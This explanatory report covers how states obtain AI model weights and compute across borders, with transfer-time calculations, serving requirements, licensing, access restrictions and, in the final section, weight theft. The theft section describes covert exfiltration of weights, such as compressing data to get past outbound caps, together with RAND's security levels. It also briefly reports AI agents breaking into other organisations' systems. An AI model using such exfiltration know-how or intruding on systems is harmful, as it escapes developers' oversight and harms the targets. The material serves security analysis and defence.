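# How fast states can move or reproduce AI models and computing power across borders

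## What has to cross a border for a state to gain an AI capability?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers. Running it requires specialised chips, which sit in data centres and use a lot of electricity. A copy of the file can be sent over a cable, but the chips have to travel by aircraft or ship, and the data centre has to be built on site.

Most countries have few AI models of their own and little computing power. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), which cites an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. All fifty of the top-ranked general models also come from those two countries. Any other government that wants such a model has to get the model file, the chips, the knowledge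 to build its own, or a connection to someone else's machines from abroad. It has gained a capability once its agencies, or firms that answer to it, can use a model for their own tasks in the volume those tasks need.

### The file and what made it

The numbers in the file are the model's weights, or parameters. A model is a network of simple calculating units, and each weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. During training, a program feeds the network vast amounts of text, images or sound and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The first stage, which uses the most computing power, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The report estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

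Inference is the use of the finished model, when chips run a question through the weights to produce an answer. Training and inference both need compute, meaning processing capacity, in practice mostly AI chips in data centres. Training a leading model takes thousands of times more hardware than running it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is among the largest models anyone can download. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a release note from vLLM, an open-source project that writes software for running models, it fits on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, or on sixteen or more B200s. A state that obtains the weights of a leading model therefore needs enough chips to run it, but not the far larger number needed to train it.

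Whether a state can obtain a model's weights depends first on the developer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer of a closed model keeps them and gives outsiders access through a service, such as a chat application or a programming interface, sometimes with the option of adapting the model to a customer's data. Once weights are published, nobody can recall the copies. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, have mostly been closed, though Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models led the best open ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

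### What the file needs around it

A working AI capability requires weights, chips, a building with power, serving software, and people who know how to use them all. The Office of Senator Banks (2026), in a letter about Chinese espionage, likened stealing weights to stealing a finished product rather than a blueprint. The comparison is right in that the thief doesn't have to train the model, but the thief still needs everything else on that list to use the weights.

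Chips are the most obvious thing a state may lack. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a count of 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large connected data centres. Of these, 132 had AI chips. They were in 33 countries, only 24 of which had the equipment for training. This count misses machines owned by a ministry or a university, so a country absent from the list may still have some chips, but probably few.

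Power and buildings hardly matter for one eight-chip server, but they matter a great deal for a very large cluster. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a 100,000-chip cluster needs 130 to 180 megawatts of grid supply and three to five billion dollars of capital, with lead times of years for power and cooling.

A state also needs serving software, much of which is free. This software loads the weights, spreads the work over the chips and handles many users at once, but a new model design can break it. Most of Kimi K3's layers, for example, keep a running summary of fixed size, while older designs store a record that grows with the text. vLLM's engineers had to rework how their engine saves and reuses earlier calculations before it could serve the model properly. Serving software also affects how much a state gets from its chips. On the same sixteen chips, vLLM roughly tripled the speed for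 a single user, from 118 to 370 tokens (pieces of words) a second, by adding a small second model that predicts several tokens ahead for the large one to check. The project ran that test on its own product, and speed for one user differs from total output.

Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that stolen designs would not get anyone far with an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits on chips. Keeping one running takes engineering teams with decades of experience. Stolen model weights are different because using them doesn't require the skill that went into training them. A shortage of skilled people instead makes it harder to run the model reliably, adapt it to a ministry's work and, above all, build its successor. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that a national staff able to test, adapt and operate models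 that others trained would cost on the order of tens of millions of dollars a year.

A state can gain an AI capability without owning every part of it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides national control over AI into layers, from chips and energy up to software, and notes that governments can control some layers and depend on foreigners for the rest.

### The routes

Each way of gaining a capability moves something different across the border and leaves the state with a different bill at home.

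| Route | What crosses the border | What the state still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised copy | Weights, by public download or under licence | Chips, power, serving software, staff |
| Theft | Weights, perhaps with some of the developer's code | The same, without the developer's help |
| Reproduction by new training | Published methods, experienced people, sometimes another model's answers | Data, researchers and a training cluster, then everything inference needs |
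| Import of chips | Hardware, bought or smuggled | Weights, power, serving software, staff |
| Remote access to a model | Questions out, answers back | An account, a connection and staff |
| Remote access to chips | Weights or training data out, results back | A model or the skill to train one, and staff |

Authorised copying is now a commercial service. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, surveys packages in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud arm and OpenAI offer governments more domestic control over infrastructure, data and locally deployed models. Buying one rarely ends a government's dependence on foreigners. In the index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, about seventy per cent of national AI projects have at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

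Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is limited evidence that none has happened, because a competent spy service would not announce a success and the victim might never notice.

Reproduction ranges in effort from training a new model from scratch to distillation, which trains one model on another's answers so that some of the ability carries over. Distillation is cheap, but it needs a stronger model to learn from, so it cannot by itself produce a model better than the leading ones. Lohn told the commission that Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic have all accused Chinese developers of distilling their models. On imports, he said that Chinese companies had smuggled billions of dollars' worth of export-controlled chips.

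Remote access is the quickest way for a state to gain an AI capability, but it is also the easiest for someone else to cut off. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to the chronology in Woodward and Rogoyski, international access to the more widely used model resumed on 1 July, nineteen days later. A ministry with the weights on its own server would have been able to keep using the model throughout.

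### Five clocks

"How fast could a country get this model?" has at least five answers, because five different clocks are running.

Five periods matter when a state acquires an AI model from abroad. The first is the time to get permission or access, through a licence, a contract, a public release or, for a thief, a way into the network. The second is the time to copy the data. The third is the time to get the copied model running and producing correct answers. The fourth is the time to useful scale, which ends when the system can carry the whole intended workload, whether for one team of analysts or an entire civil service. The fifth is how long the model stays worth having before newer ones overtake it. This period starts when the developer releases the model, however late the copy arrives.

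Kimi K3 shows how easily the times needed to obtain a model, copy it and set it running can be confused. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 but did not publish the weights until 27 July, so for eleven days outsiders could not copy them, however fast their connection. vLLM's software supported the model on the day the weights were released because developers had prepared for it in advance. Five days earlier, vLLM (2026) had described changes already made to the core of its engine, and Moonshot had contributed code. Baseten's *Kimi K3 is here. Try it now*, by a company that hosts models for customers, also describes testing early builds with the software's developers. Someone who stole an unfamiliar closed model could not count on that sort of help, unless they stole the serving code too.

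An invented case shows how the steps combine. A government wants to run a foreign closed model on its own soil, for all its ministries. The licence takes four months to negotiate. Copying the file takes a day. The chips arrive six months after the order, and a hall with enough power takes eighteen months to build. Once everything is in place, installation and testing need another month. The government starts the licence talks, the chip order and the building on the same morning, so the total is

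the longest of (licence + copying), (chips) and (hall), plus installation: 18 + 1 = 19 months.

A cable ten times faster would save no time here, because the file would only sit on a disk for longer. A quicker licence would not help either. If the government finds an empty hall with a good power supply, the chips become the slowest step and the total drops from nineteen months to seven. If it also owns enough idle chips, the licence becomes the slowest step and the total is five months and a day. If it then settles for an open-weight model, it needs no licence talks and the total falls to a month and a day, with no change in copying speed. Even in the nineteen-month case, a single server in an existing computer room could have given one department a trial version long before the hall was finished. An official could then truthfully say that the country "has" the model while most ministries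 are still waiting for it.

The nineteen-month version looks even worse if open models trail closed ones by less than a year. By the time the hall opens, the government could probably download a free model about as good as the one it licensed, so the licence would need to cover successor models to keep its advantage.

### Whose capability, and under whose law

"A state" can mean a ministry or intelligence service, a company the government directs (such as HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's national AI champion), or a private firm that merely operates under the state's laws. These groups do not always have the same aims. According to Lohn, Chinese companies were smuggling American chips while their government's policy was to favour domestic suppliers, even if that meant shortages. A private firm's chips add to the state's capability only to the extent that the state can order or persuade the firm to use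 them on its behalf.

Several states can claim authority over the same data centre, wherever it is located. If an American company runs a data centre in Chile for a Brazilian bank, Chile can claim authority because the centre is on its territory (the territorial principle), and the United States can because the company is American (the nationality principle). Brazil may also assert a claim because the users and their data are Brazilian. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024, to estimate how common such overlaps are. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of their investment value, which the paper used as a stand-in for computing capacity. Adding the 54% of world capacity located in the United States, the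 paper calculated that the United States could claim some authority over roughly 76% of the total.

That figure is uncertain because 36% of the investment value has no identified operator and Chinese projects are badly under-reported. A legal claim also falls well short of control. Richardson and colleagues stress that control depends on enforcement power, international agreements and whether the company cooperates.

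*Beyond Training* (2026) summarises a scheme by Hawkins and colleagues that considers the nationality of the company supplying the chips, as well as the territory and the provider's nationality. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify.

The June 2026 order restricted access based on the user's nationality. It covered foreign nationals living in the United States, so it applied to a French engineer in California querying an American company's model on an American server. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because Anthropic, not the platforms, had to comply with the order.

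## How long does it take to copy a model to another country and set it running?

Once a government has permission to copy a model, or a public link to it, the copying time depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection. For an open-weight model, anyone can work out the size from two published numbers:

file size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The formula divides by eight because a byte is eight bits. According to Moonshot AI's data sheet, *Kimi K3*, the model stores its 2.8 trillion parameters in a four-bit format. The formula gives 2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes (TB). The real file is a little larger. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, counted 1,560,936,091,448 bytes after a full download (*Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference*, 2026). That is 1.56 TB, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. The extra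 bytes come from scaling factors stored with each block of weights and from parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher precision.

The time to send the file is

time in seconds = file size in bits ÷ sustained rate in bits per second

Kimi K3's file is about 12.5 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 3.5 hours at one gigabit per second (Gb/s), the speed of a good household fibre line, 21 minutes at 10 Gb/s, and two minutes at 100 Gb/s. The rate in the formula is the speed the whole chain can sustain, so a slow disk at either end slows the copy as much as a slow cable.

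OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their leading closed models, so outsiders must guess the sizes to use the formula. Even a bad guess gives a time of hours or days, as the two hypothetical models at the bottom of this table show. All the times in the table are calculated.

| File | Size | At 1 Gb/s | At 10 Gb/s | At 100 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 as published | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes | 2 minutes |
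| Kimi K3 if stored at 16 bits | 5.6 TB | 12 hours | 75 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Invented model, 10 trillion parameters at 8 bits | 10 TB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| Invented model, 10 trillion parameters at 16 bits | 20 TB | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |

### What engineers have measured

In 2025 the company Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model using machines offered by contributors around the world. These machines answered practice questions with the current weights, and central machines used the scored answers to adjust the weights. Prime Intellect then had to send each new version to every contributor. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team cut each version into pieces and passed them through relay servers, so that contributors could start downloading before the relays held the whole file. Each contributor's machine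 then computed a checksum, a short number derived from the entire file, and discarded its copy if the checksum didn't match the trainers'.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that sending 62 GB to the workers in that run took 14 minutes on average. That is about 0.6 Gb/s, and at that rate sending Kimi K3 would take six hours. A state should be able to send it faster, because contributors to the run could use consumer hardware and the relays limited how fast any one address could make requests.

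Hyperstack's download of Kimi K3 was roughly ten times as fast. On 28 July 2026, the day after Moonshot published the weights, four of Hyperstack's servers in Canada each downloaded the complete file from Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models. All four finished in about 32 minutes, at 6.5 Gb/s per server and 26 Gb/s combined. These are a vendor's own figures from a single run. Hugging Face may have sent the file from somewhere nearby, so the download may not have crossed a border.

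*AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives speeds of 1 to 10 Gb/s for links between different clouds or regions. Machines at nearby providers may get 5 to 10 Gb/s, and machines on different continents 1 to 3 Gb/s. Over one of these ordinary rented connections, Kimi K3 would take between 70 minutes and 3.5 hours to reach another continent. The paper also mentions training systems that rely on dedicated links of more than 80 Gb/s between data centres. A government with such a link could copy the file in under three minutes.

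Reported times for transfers inside a single cluster are much shorter. In *Updating 1T parameters in seconds*, LMSYS, the group behind the serving program SGLang, reports moving the trillion parameters of the older Kimi K2 (about 1 TB) in 7.2 seconds, compared with 53 seconds using the standard method. That works out to around 1,100 Gb/s, hundreds of times the rate between continents. Moonshot AI's *Checkpoint Engine*, a tool for the same job, updates the same model across thousands of chips in about 20 seconds.

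That speed depends on equipment that fits in one building. The servers in the LMSYS test used InfiniBand, a network whose cards write directly into another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. Many servers sent at once, each passing its piece of the model directly to the machine that needed it, so the total speed was the sum of many separate links. Even one machine in such a cluster has far more bandwidth than a cloud customer gets across an ocean. In the test system of *When Shards Fly* (2026), each server had four links of 400 Gb/s, or 1,600 Gb/s in total. On a long route, many customers share the cable, and the sender has to detect and resend any data lost on the way.

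LMSYS also left setup time out of its measurement. It timed the interval between pausing a model that was already running and resuming it with new weights. The receiving machines had already loaded their software and set aside memory, and in an early design preparing the memory alone took tens of seconds. A new data centre abroad has none of this in place. A government could lease enough cable to match the cluster's transfer rate, but that would save about 20 minutes compared with a 10 Gb/s line.

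Later versions of a model may need much less data than the first copy. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 per cent of the weights, in the form used to run the model, stay the same between steps of reinforcement learning, the late stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts. Sending only the changed values cut the traffic more than a hundredfold and still gave the receiver an exact copy. The saving shrinks when many steps separate two versions; earlier work cited in the paper found that 5 to 30 per cent of weights changed over longer stretches. It disappears if the developer trains a new model from scratch or changes the design. A ministry with a licensed model could therefore receive frequent small updates without much data transfer, but would probably have to copy each new generation in full.

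### Ukraine's ten petabytes

Model files are small compared with other data a state may want to move. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine began copying official records to foreign data centres, and the usual figure for the total is 10 petabytes (PB), or 10,000 TB. Copying that much at 10 Gb/s takes 93 days. Kimi K3's file is about 6,400 times smaller than those records.

The fullest account is Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future*. Ukrainian law required some government and private data to stay on servers inside the country until parliament changed it a week before the invasion. On Thursday 24 February, the day the invasion began, staff of Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, met Ukrainian officials. By Saturday morning a set of rugged storage devices had reached Kraków in Poland, and by early Sunday they were in Ukraine. The Los Angeles Times'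 *Out of a war zone and into the cloud* (2022) places the first meeting at the Ukrainian embassy in London, where an AWS director and the ambassador listed the most essential records, including the population register, land ownership, tax payments and bank records.

The devices can have carried only a small part of the data at first. Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022) reports three, each holding up to 80 TB. That is 240 TB in total, or 2.4 per cent of the data, and moving all 10 PB would take 125 full devices. The Irish Times (2022) mentions these three "and more". According to the Los Angeles Times, much of the information went over secure networks, while the loaded devices travelled back to Amazon.

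Amazon's 10 PB total covers 42 government authorities, 24 universities, a large online school and dozens of companies. PrivatBank, Ukraine's largest bank and state-owned since 2016, moved 4 PB on its own. The press reports rely on the same few people as Amazon's account, mainly AWS staff and Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, who spoke at an Amazon conference. There is little reason to doubt that the move was very large, but nobody independent seems to have checked the 10 PB figure.

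Amazon puts the total at over 10 PB by the fourth month of the war, and the Los Angeles Times gave the same round number in December. Those figures imply an average rate of about 8 Gb/s up to the first date and 3 Gb/s up to the second, including data carried on the devices. Both rates are close to the speed at which a single Hyperstack server downloaded Kimi K3.

PrivatBank's move to Amazon's cloud involved much more than copying data. According to an AWS case study, the bank moved its main data centre in under 43 days and its second over another six months. At 10 Gb/s, 4 PB would take 37 days to transfer, so copying could account for much of the first period. But the bank also had to move 500 applications and thousands of servers, and it began with fewer than ten staff who knew how to build on Amazon's cloud. It chose services as close as possible to its old ones and put off modernising.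 Meanwhile, its customers were making 2.5 million transactions an hour, so the records kept changing. A model is much easier to move because it is a finished set of files that nobody alters during the copying.

It rarely makes sense to ship a model on a disk, because sending it over a network is usually faster. A full 80 TB device that spends three days in transit delivers data at the equivalent of 2.5 Gb/s. If it carries only Kimi K3, the rate falls to 0.05 Gb/s, which is slower than most office connections. Shipping still makes sense when the receiving network has no outside connection, as with many classified systems, or for very large training datasets, like those that Chinese engineers have reportedly flown to Malaysia on hard drives.

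### Finding enough memory

To run a copied model at a useful speed, its operator has to load the weights from disk into the memory of the AI chips. Kimi K3 needs a lot of memory relative to the computation it does. Each of its main layers contains 896 groups of weights, known as experts, and uses 16 of them for each token, so only 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters are used in any one step. But the next token may use different experts, so all of them have to be in memory.

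A common type of server holds eight of Nvidia's H200 chips with 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB in total. Kimi K3's file is 1,561 GB, which is too large for one of these servers, but two are enough. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a page of recommended settings, uses two. NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* describes a larger setup with 32 H200s. The extra memory is useful because the chips also store working data for every conversation in progress.

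A state with older chips can still run the model, but it needs more of them. Hyperstack used 32 H100s, which hold about 80 GB each, even though vLLM's recommendations left that chip out. Nineteen H100s would have enough memory for the file alone, but Hyperstack's method gives every chip an equal slice of every layer, and Kimi K3's layers divide evenly into 16 or 32 slices but not into 19 or 24. Each of 16 slices would be too big for an H100, so Hyperstack needed 32. This requirement comes from Hyperstack's method rather than from the model, since Lambda, another cloud company, divides the layers between two servers and slices each layer only eight ways.

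Quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, can shrink the model enough to fit on a single server. In August 2026, a group called QuantTrio published a version of Kimi K3 that uses about 2.5 bits for each expert weight. *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* reports that this version takes up 899 GiB (965 GB) and runs on one server with eight H200s. The conversion took 35 to 40 minutes on the same kind of server and required no training data.

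It is unclear how much quality the model loses, because QuantTrio ran no formal benchmark. It warns that users should test the model on their own work. QuantTrio did measure how far the shrunken weights depart from the originals. The typical error was about 18 per cent of the weights' own size at three bits and 45 per cent at two bits, and most of the experts are stored at two bits. Errors in the weights do not translate directly into wrong answers. A ministry that installs this version would have a working model on half the hardware, but it couldn't assume that Moonshot's published scores still apply.

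### Starting the model and checking its answers

Starting a very large model takes minutes, and reading the weights from disk is usually the slowest part. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* reports that Ling-2.6-1T, a model with a trillion parameters, took 527 seconds (8.8 minutes) to start on eight Nvidia chips, including 495 seconds to load the weights. LMSYS cut restarts to about half a minute by leaving the weights in the chips' memory. That helps after a crash, but the first start still takes the full time.

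Kimi K3 took 11 minutes to start on Hyperstack's 32 chips. The four servers took 41 seconds to connect to one another and a little over five minutes to load the weights. Most of the remaining time was spent setting aside memory and preparing the calculations. Including the 32-minute download, Hyperstack went from a public link to a working model in about 45 minutes, not counting the time to rent and set up the servers. Hyperstack owned the chips, and SGLang's developers had already published settings for this exact arrangement. A government without those advantages would need at least 45 minutes.

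A model can start without errors and still give bad answers. The checksum shows that the file is intact, but not that the serving software does the right arithmetic with it. Baseten warns that bugs are common when engineers hurry to support a new model. It tested its service repeatedly with Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of checks for common failures, such as errors when the model calls outside tools. It then tried many configurations to find a good one for its chips and its customers' traffic. Hyperstack did lighter testing, with a conversation, two tool calls and a picture.

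Chips from another maker, or even another generation, can require new low-level code. Nvidia's newest chips multiply Kimi K3's four-bit weights directly, but the H100 can't, so Hyperstack used a routine that expands each block of weights to 16 bits inside the calculation and then discards the copy. This saves memory but slows the calculation. LMSYS found that weights prepared for one type of chip can load normally on another and then produce garbage, so it added a check to block such mismatches.

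Porting a model to a different kind of chip doesn't always delay its launch. vLLM's settings page, dated the day Kimi K3 was released, lists the model as verified on AMD's MI355X as well as on Nvidia chips. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports that Moonshot also tested it on processors from other vendors. But because vLLM had a head start, we can't tell from the date how long the port took. For a chip no one had prepared for, porting could take much longer than copying the model, especially if the state had to do it without the developer's help.

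### How soon foreign hosts offered the models

Release dates give a rough test of all these steps together, since a company that sells access to a model has copied it, started it and at least briefly checked it. Kimi K3's weights came out on 27 July, and Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven providers were offering the model that day through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes questions on to competing hosts. Together AI (2026) announced on 29 July that the model was live on its servers in the United States.

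Some of these companies had early access or a partnership with Moonshot. Umans AI had neither, according to its *Kimi K3 from day zero*. The company says it started from the public download and served the model on release day, using serving software it was already running. It credits same-day support in vLLM and SGLang, so it still relied on other people's preparation.

The largest cloud providers have tended to follow within days or weeks of a model's release. DeepSeek released R1, a Chinese reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. Microsoft announced it on its cloud on 29 January and Amazon on 30 January, although Amazon's customers had to set up the model on rented machines themselves until a fully managed version came in March. The gap was similar a year later for Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model. AWS's *Kimi K2.5* gives its launch date as 27 January 2026. It reached Microsoft's platform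 on 6 February (RashaudSavage, 2026, *Kimi-K2.5 Now in Microsoft Foundry*) and Amazon's on 10 February (AWS, 2026, *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*). Copying the file takes only minutes or hours, so testing, contracts and commercial priorities more likely explain these delays of ten and fourteen days.

Kimi K3 appeared on Microsoft's platform sooner, by 30 July, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Microsoft had not set up the model itself. *FW-Kimi-K3*, Microsoft's catalogue entry, says that another company, Fireworks, runs the model and that customers' data leaves Microsoft's systems. If a government bought Kimi K3 through Microsoft because of Microsoft's rules about where data may be stored, those rules would not apply.

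Needing permission can also delay a large host after the weights are public. Willison points out that under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates together have more than 20 million dollars in revenue over twelve months. Vercel's *Kimi K3* does include Amazon's platform in a later list of 18 hosts, one of which is Moonshot.

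### From one copy to a national service

Hyperstack's 32 chips had enough capacity for a demonstration or a small team, but far too little for a country. They could handle at most 49 requests at once, and the company's log shows room for 140,352 tokens of text across all requests, or about 2,900 each if shared equally. Hyperstack advertises Kimi K3's full context (the amount of text the model can consider at one time) of a million tokens, but a single request of that length does not appear to fit.

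QuantTrio's measurements allow a rough estimate of what a country would need. Its one server of eight H200s produced about 57 tokens a second for a single user. With 64 requests at once, the total rose to between 800 and 900, or some 13 tokens a second for each user. Suppose that a civil servant asks for 20 answers in an eight-hour day, and that each answer uses 1,000 tokens. That is a modest allowance, because Kimi K3 always produces some reasoning before it answers, and the reasoning counts too. At 850 tokens a second, the server produces

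850 × 28,800 seconds = 24.5 million tokens a day,

or 24,500 answers, enough for about 1,200 people. A civil service of 500,000 would need about 408 servers with 3,264 chips, even if everyone spread their questions evenly over the day. If half the questions came in the two busiest hours, it would need twice as many. A public service for 20 million people, each asking for ten such answers over a sixteen-hour day, would need about 4,100 servers and 33,000 chips.

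These figures are calculated from one hobby-scale test and could be wrong by a large factor in either direction. QuantTrio used short questions and timed only the writing of the answers, so long documents would slow the server down. But it did not use the small prediction model that made vLLM's service faster, and a professional team with newer chips would probably get much more from each chip. Even if that team got ten times as much, the civil service would still need 41 servers, or about 330 chips.

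The extra servers add almost nothing to the copying time. The file crosses the border once, in 21 minutes at 10 Gb/s, and then spreads through the local cluster at the speeds that LMSYS and Moonshot measured.

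## How fast could a state take a model without permission?

Over a good connection, a state stealing a model would need the same minutes or hours to copy the weights across a border as a licensed customer. But it would first have to gain access to the machines that hold the weights, then move the data without the owner noticing. Nobody has published a measured time for a state stealing a leading model, so any figure for the whole operation is a judgement.

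### Getting in, copying and staying hidden

Gaining access can take anything from almost no time to several years. *Threat Model*, a page on systems meant to withstand the strongest attackers, describes a hypothetical worst case for defenders to plan against, in which about 1,000 experts work for years with up to a billion dollars. A spy service that already had an agent on the staff, or access gained for some other purpose, could skip most of the wait. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, states also build tools and networks that they reuse many times, so one more operation costs them far less than its total budget suggests.

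A state can start looking for a way into a developer's network before the model exists. If it spent two years trying to steal one particular model, that model would probably be no better by then than those available as free downloads. An intelligence service that stayed inside the network for those two years could instead take each new model as its training finished, perhaps before the public launch. Such a theft might take days measured from the end of training, but years measured from the start of the operation.

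The size of the file matters mainly because a large transfer is easier to notice. A model's answers are mostly text and take up little space, so a developer can cap the total flow of data out of the machines that hold the weights. At one megabit per second, a file the size of Kimi K3's would take almost five months to transfer. Some experts RAND consulted thought such caps were extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought they would cripple the service and fail to stop thieves. Brown and colleagues reported in January 2026 that compression could cut a covert transfer from months to days, though they modelled only one scenario and ran their tests on small AI models.

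Until the copy is complete, a developer who notices the theft can stop it. Afterwards nobody can get the file back, but discovery still hurts the thief, because the developer will close off its access before the next model is ready and the developer's government may retaliate. The need for secrecy probably also limits how the thief can use the model. A small intelligence unit might run it undetected for years, but a government that offered it to half a million civil servants would struggle to hide its origin.

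RAND doubts that lacking the model's design would stop a thief from using stolen weights. The design contains much less information than the weights, many engineers need to know it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of the leading AI companies. It then sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) to match. A developer at a given level can probably stop attackers in the matching class or any weaker one.

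| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what RAND asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Ordinary commercial security, records of who had access |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted access through software that hinders copying, two independent layers of security |
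| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

To decide what belonged at each level, RAND listed 38 ways to obtain model weights and asked the experts which attackers could carry out each one. Probably only a state could carry out eight of them. A company that has prepared only for criminals and dishonest employees may never have considered those eight.

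The same spy agency can belong in either of the last two rows, depending on how badly it wants the model. RAND expects the leading agencies to be able to run more than a hundred standard operations a year, but only a handful of top-priority ones. It cites a press report that American agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. So a state may fail against SL4 defences if it treats the model as one target among hundreds, but could overcome them if it made the model a national priority.

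RAND's security levels describe how hard it would be to steal a model but don't estimate how long the theft would take. A capable state would probably get into a developer at SL2, but we can't infer from the level whether it would need a week or a year.

The upper levels are also much less certain than the lower ones. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 required, but their opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would already stop everyone to thinking that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

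### How well developers guard their weights

The most direct public estimate of developers' security comes from *Security*, a talk given in May 2025. Thiergart (2025) judged that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were far behind the rest. She added that some developers still kept weights on researchers' laptops as well as in data centres. If she was right, most of these companies could not count on stopping a crime syndicate or a hostile employee, let alone a state.

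The estimate was informal, and Thiergart said that no company publishes its level. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants American developers to be able to adopt SL5 by about May 2028. Someone in her position knows the companies well but also has a reason to stress how far they have to go.

Members of Congress have since asked the companies about the security of their models. In April 2026 the Office of Senator Banks published a letter asking each company whether it could "robustly secure model weights" against Chinese attackers, and how many people had privileged access to them. Around the start of October, Representative Ro Khanna asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to reach their weights, and details of the companies' defences. None of them immediately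 commented to Reuters. They may have been more open in private, as Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) mentions classified briefings between Congress and leading AI firms.

In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first version of a standard for SL5 data centres. Engineers were still writing down what SL5 should require, so it is unlikely that any developer had reached it.

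Tools for attack have improved since Thiergart's talk, and defences may have too. She mentioned that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system that most servers run. She also urged developers to treat their own models as possible insider threats. By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. RAND conducted its interviews in 2024, too early to take these break-ins into account.

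### The public record of theft

Bengio and colleagues found that no theft of weights had been publicly documented and confirmed by December 2025, and this still seems to hold a year later, at least for frontier models. Alper wrote that few cases were known of malicious actors stealing weights, in a Reuters story on Khanna's letters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. "Few" is looser than "none", and may include leaks. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published the results of an investigation into Chinese models. One of its five headline findings is that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models through distillation. None is about stolen weights, though the report also has a classified annex.

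The best-known losses of weights were leaks by people the developer had trusted with a copy. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and by early March it was circulating freely online. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models. RAND counts the first as a clear case of a developer permanently losing control of a leading model, and the second as an arguable one. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's network, and afterward anyone, including any state, could download the weights.

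Two break-ins at Fireworks, the company that runs Kimi K3 for Microsoft's customers, came closer to theft. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October 2026 and blamed a well-known criminal group that was after money. In the second, on 24 October, intruders reached the company's development machines and gained access to datasets and other AI-related data. According to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, the intruders in the first break-in could in some cases reach customers' partly finished models. That doesn't prove they copied any, and the models were customers' projects, not the weights of a leading closed model.

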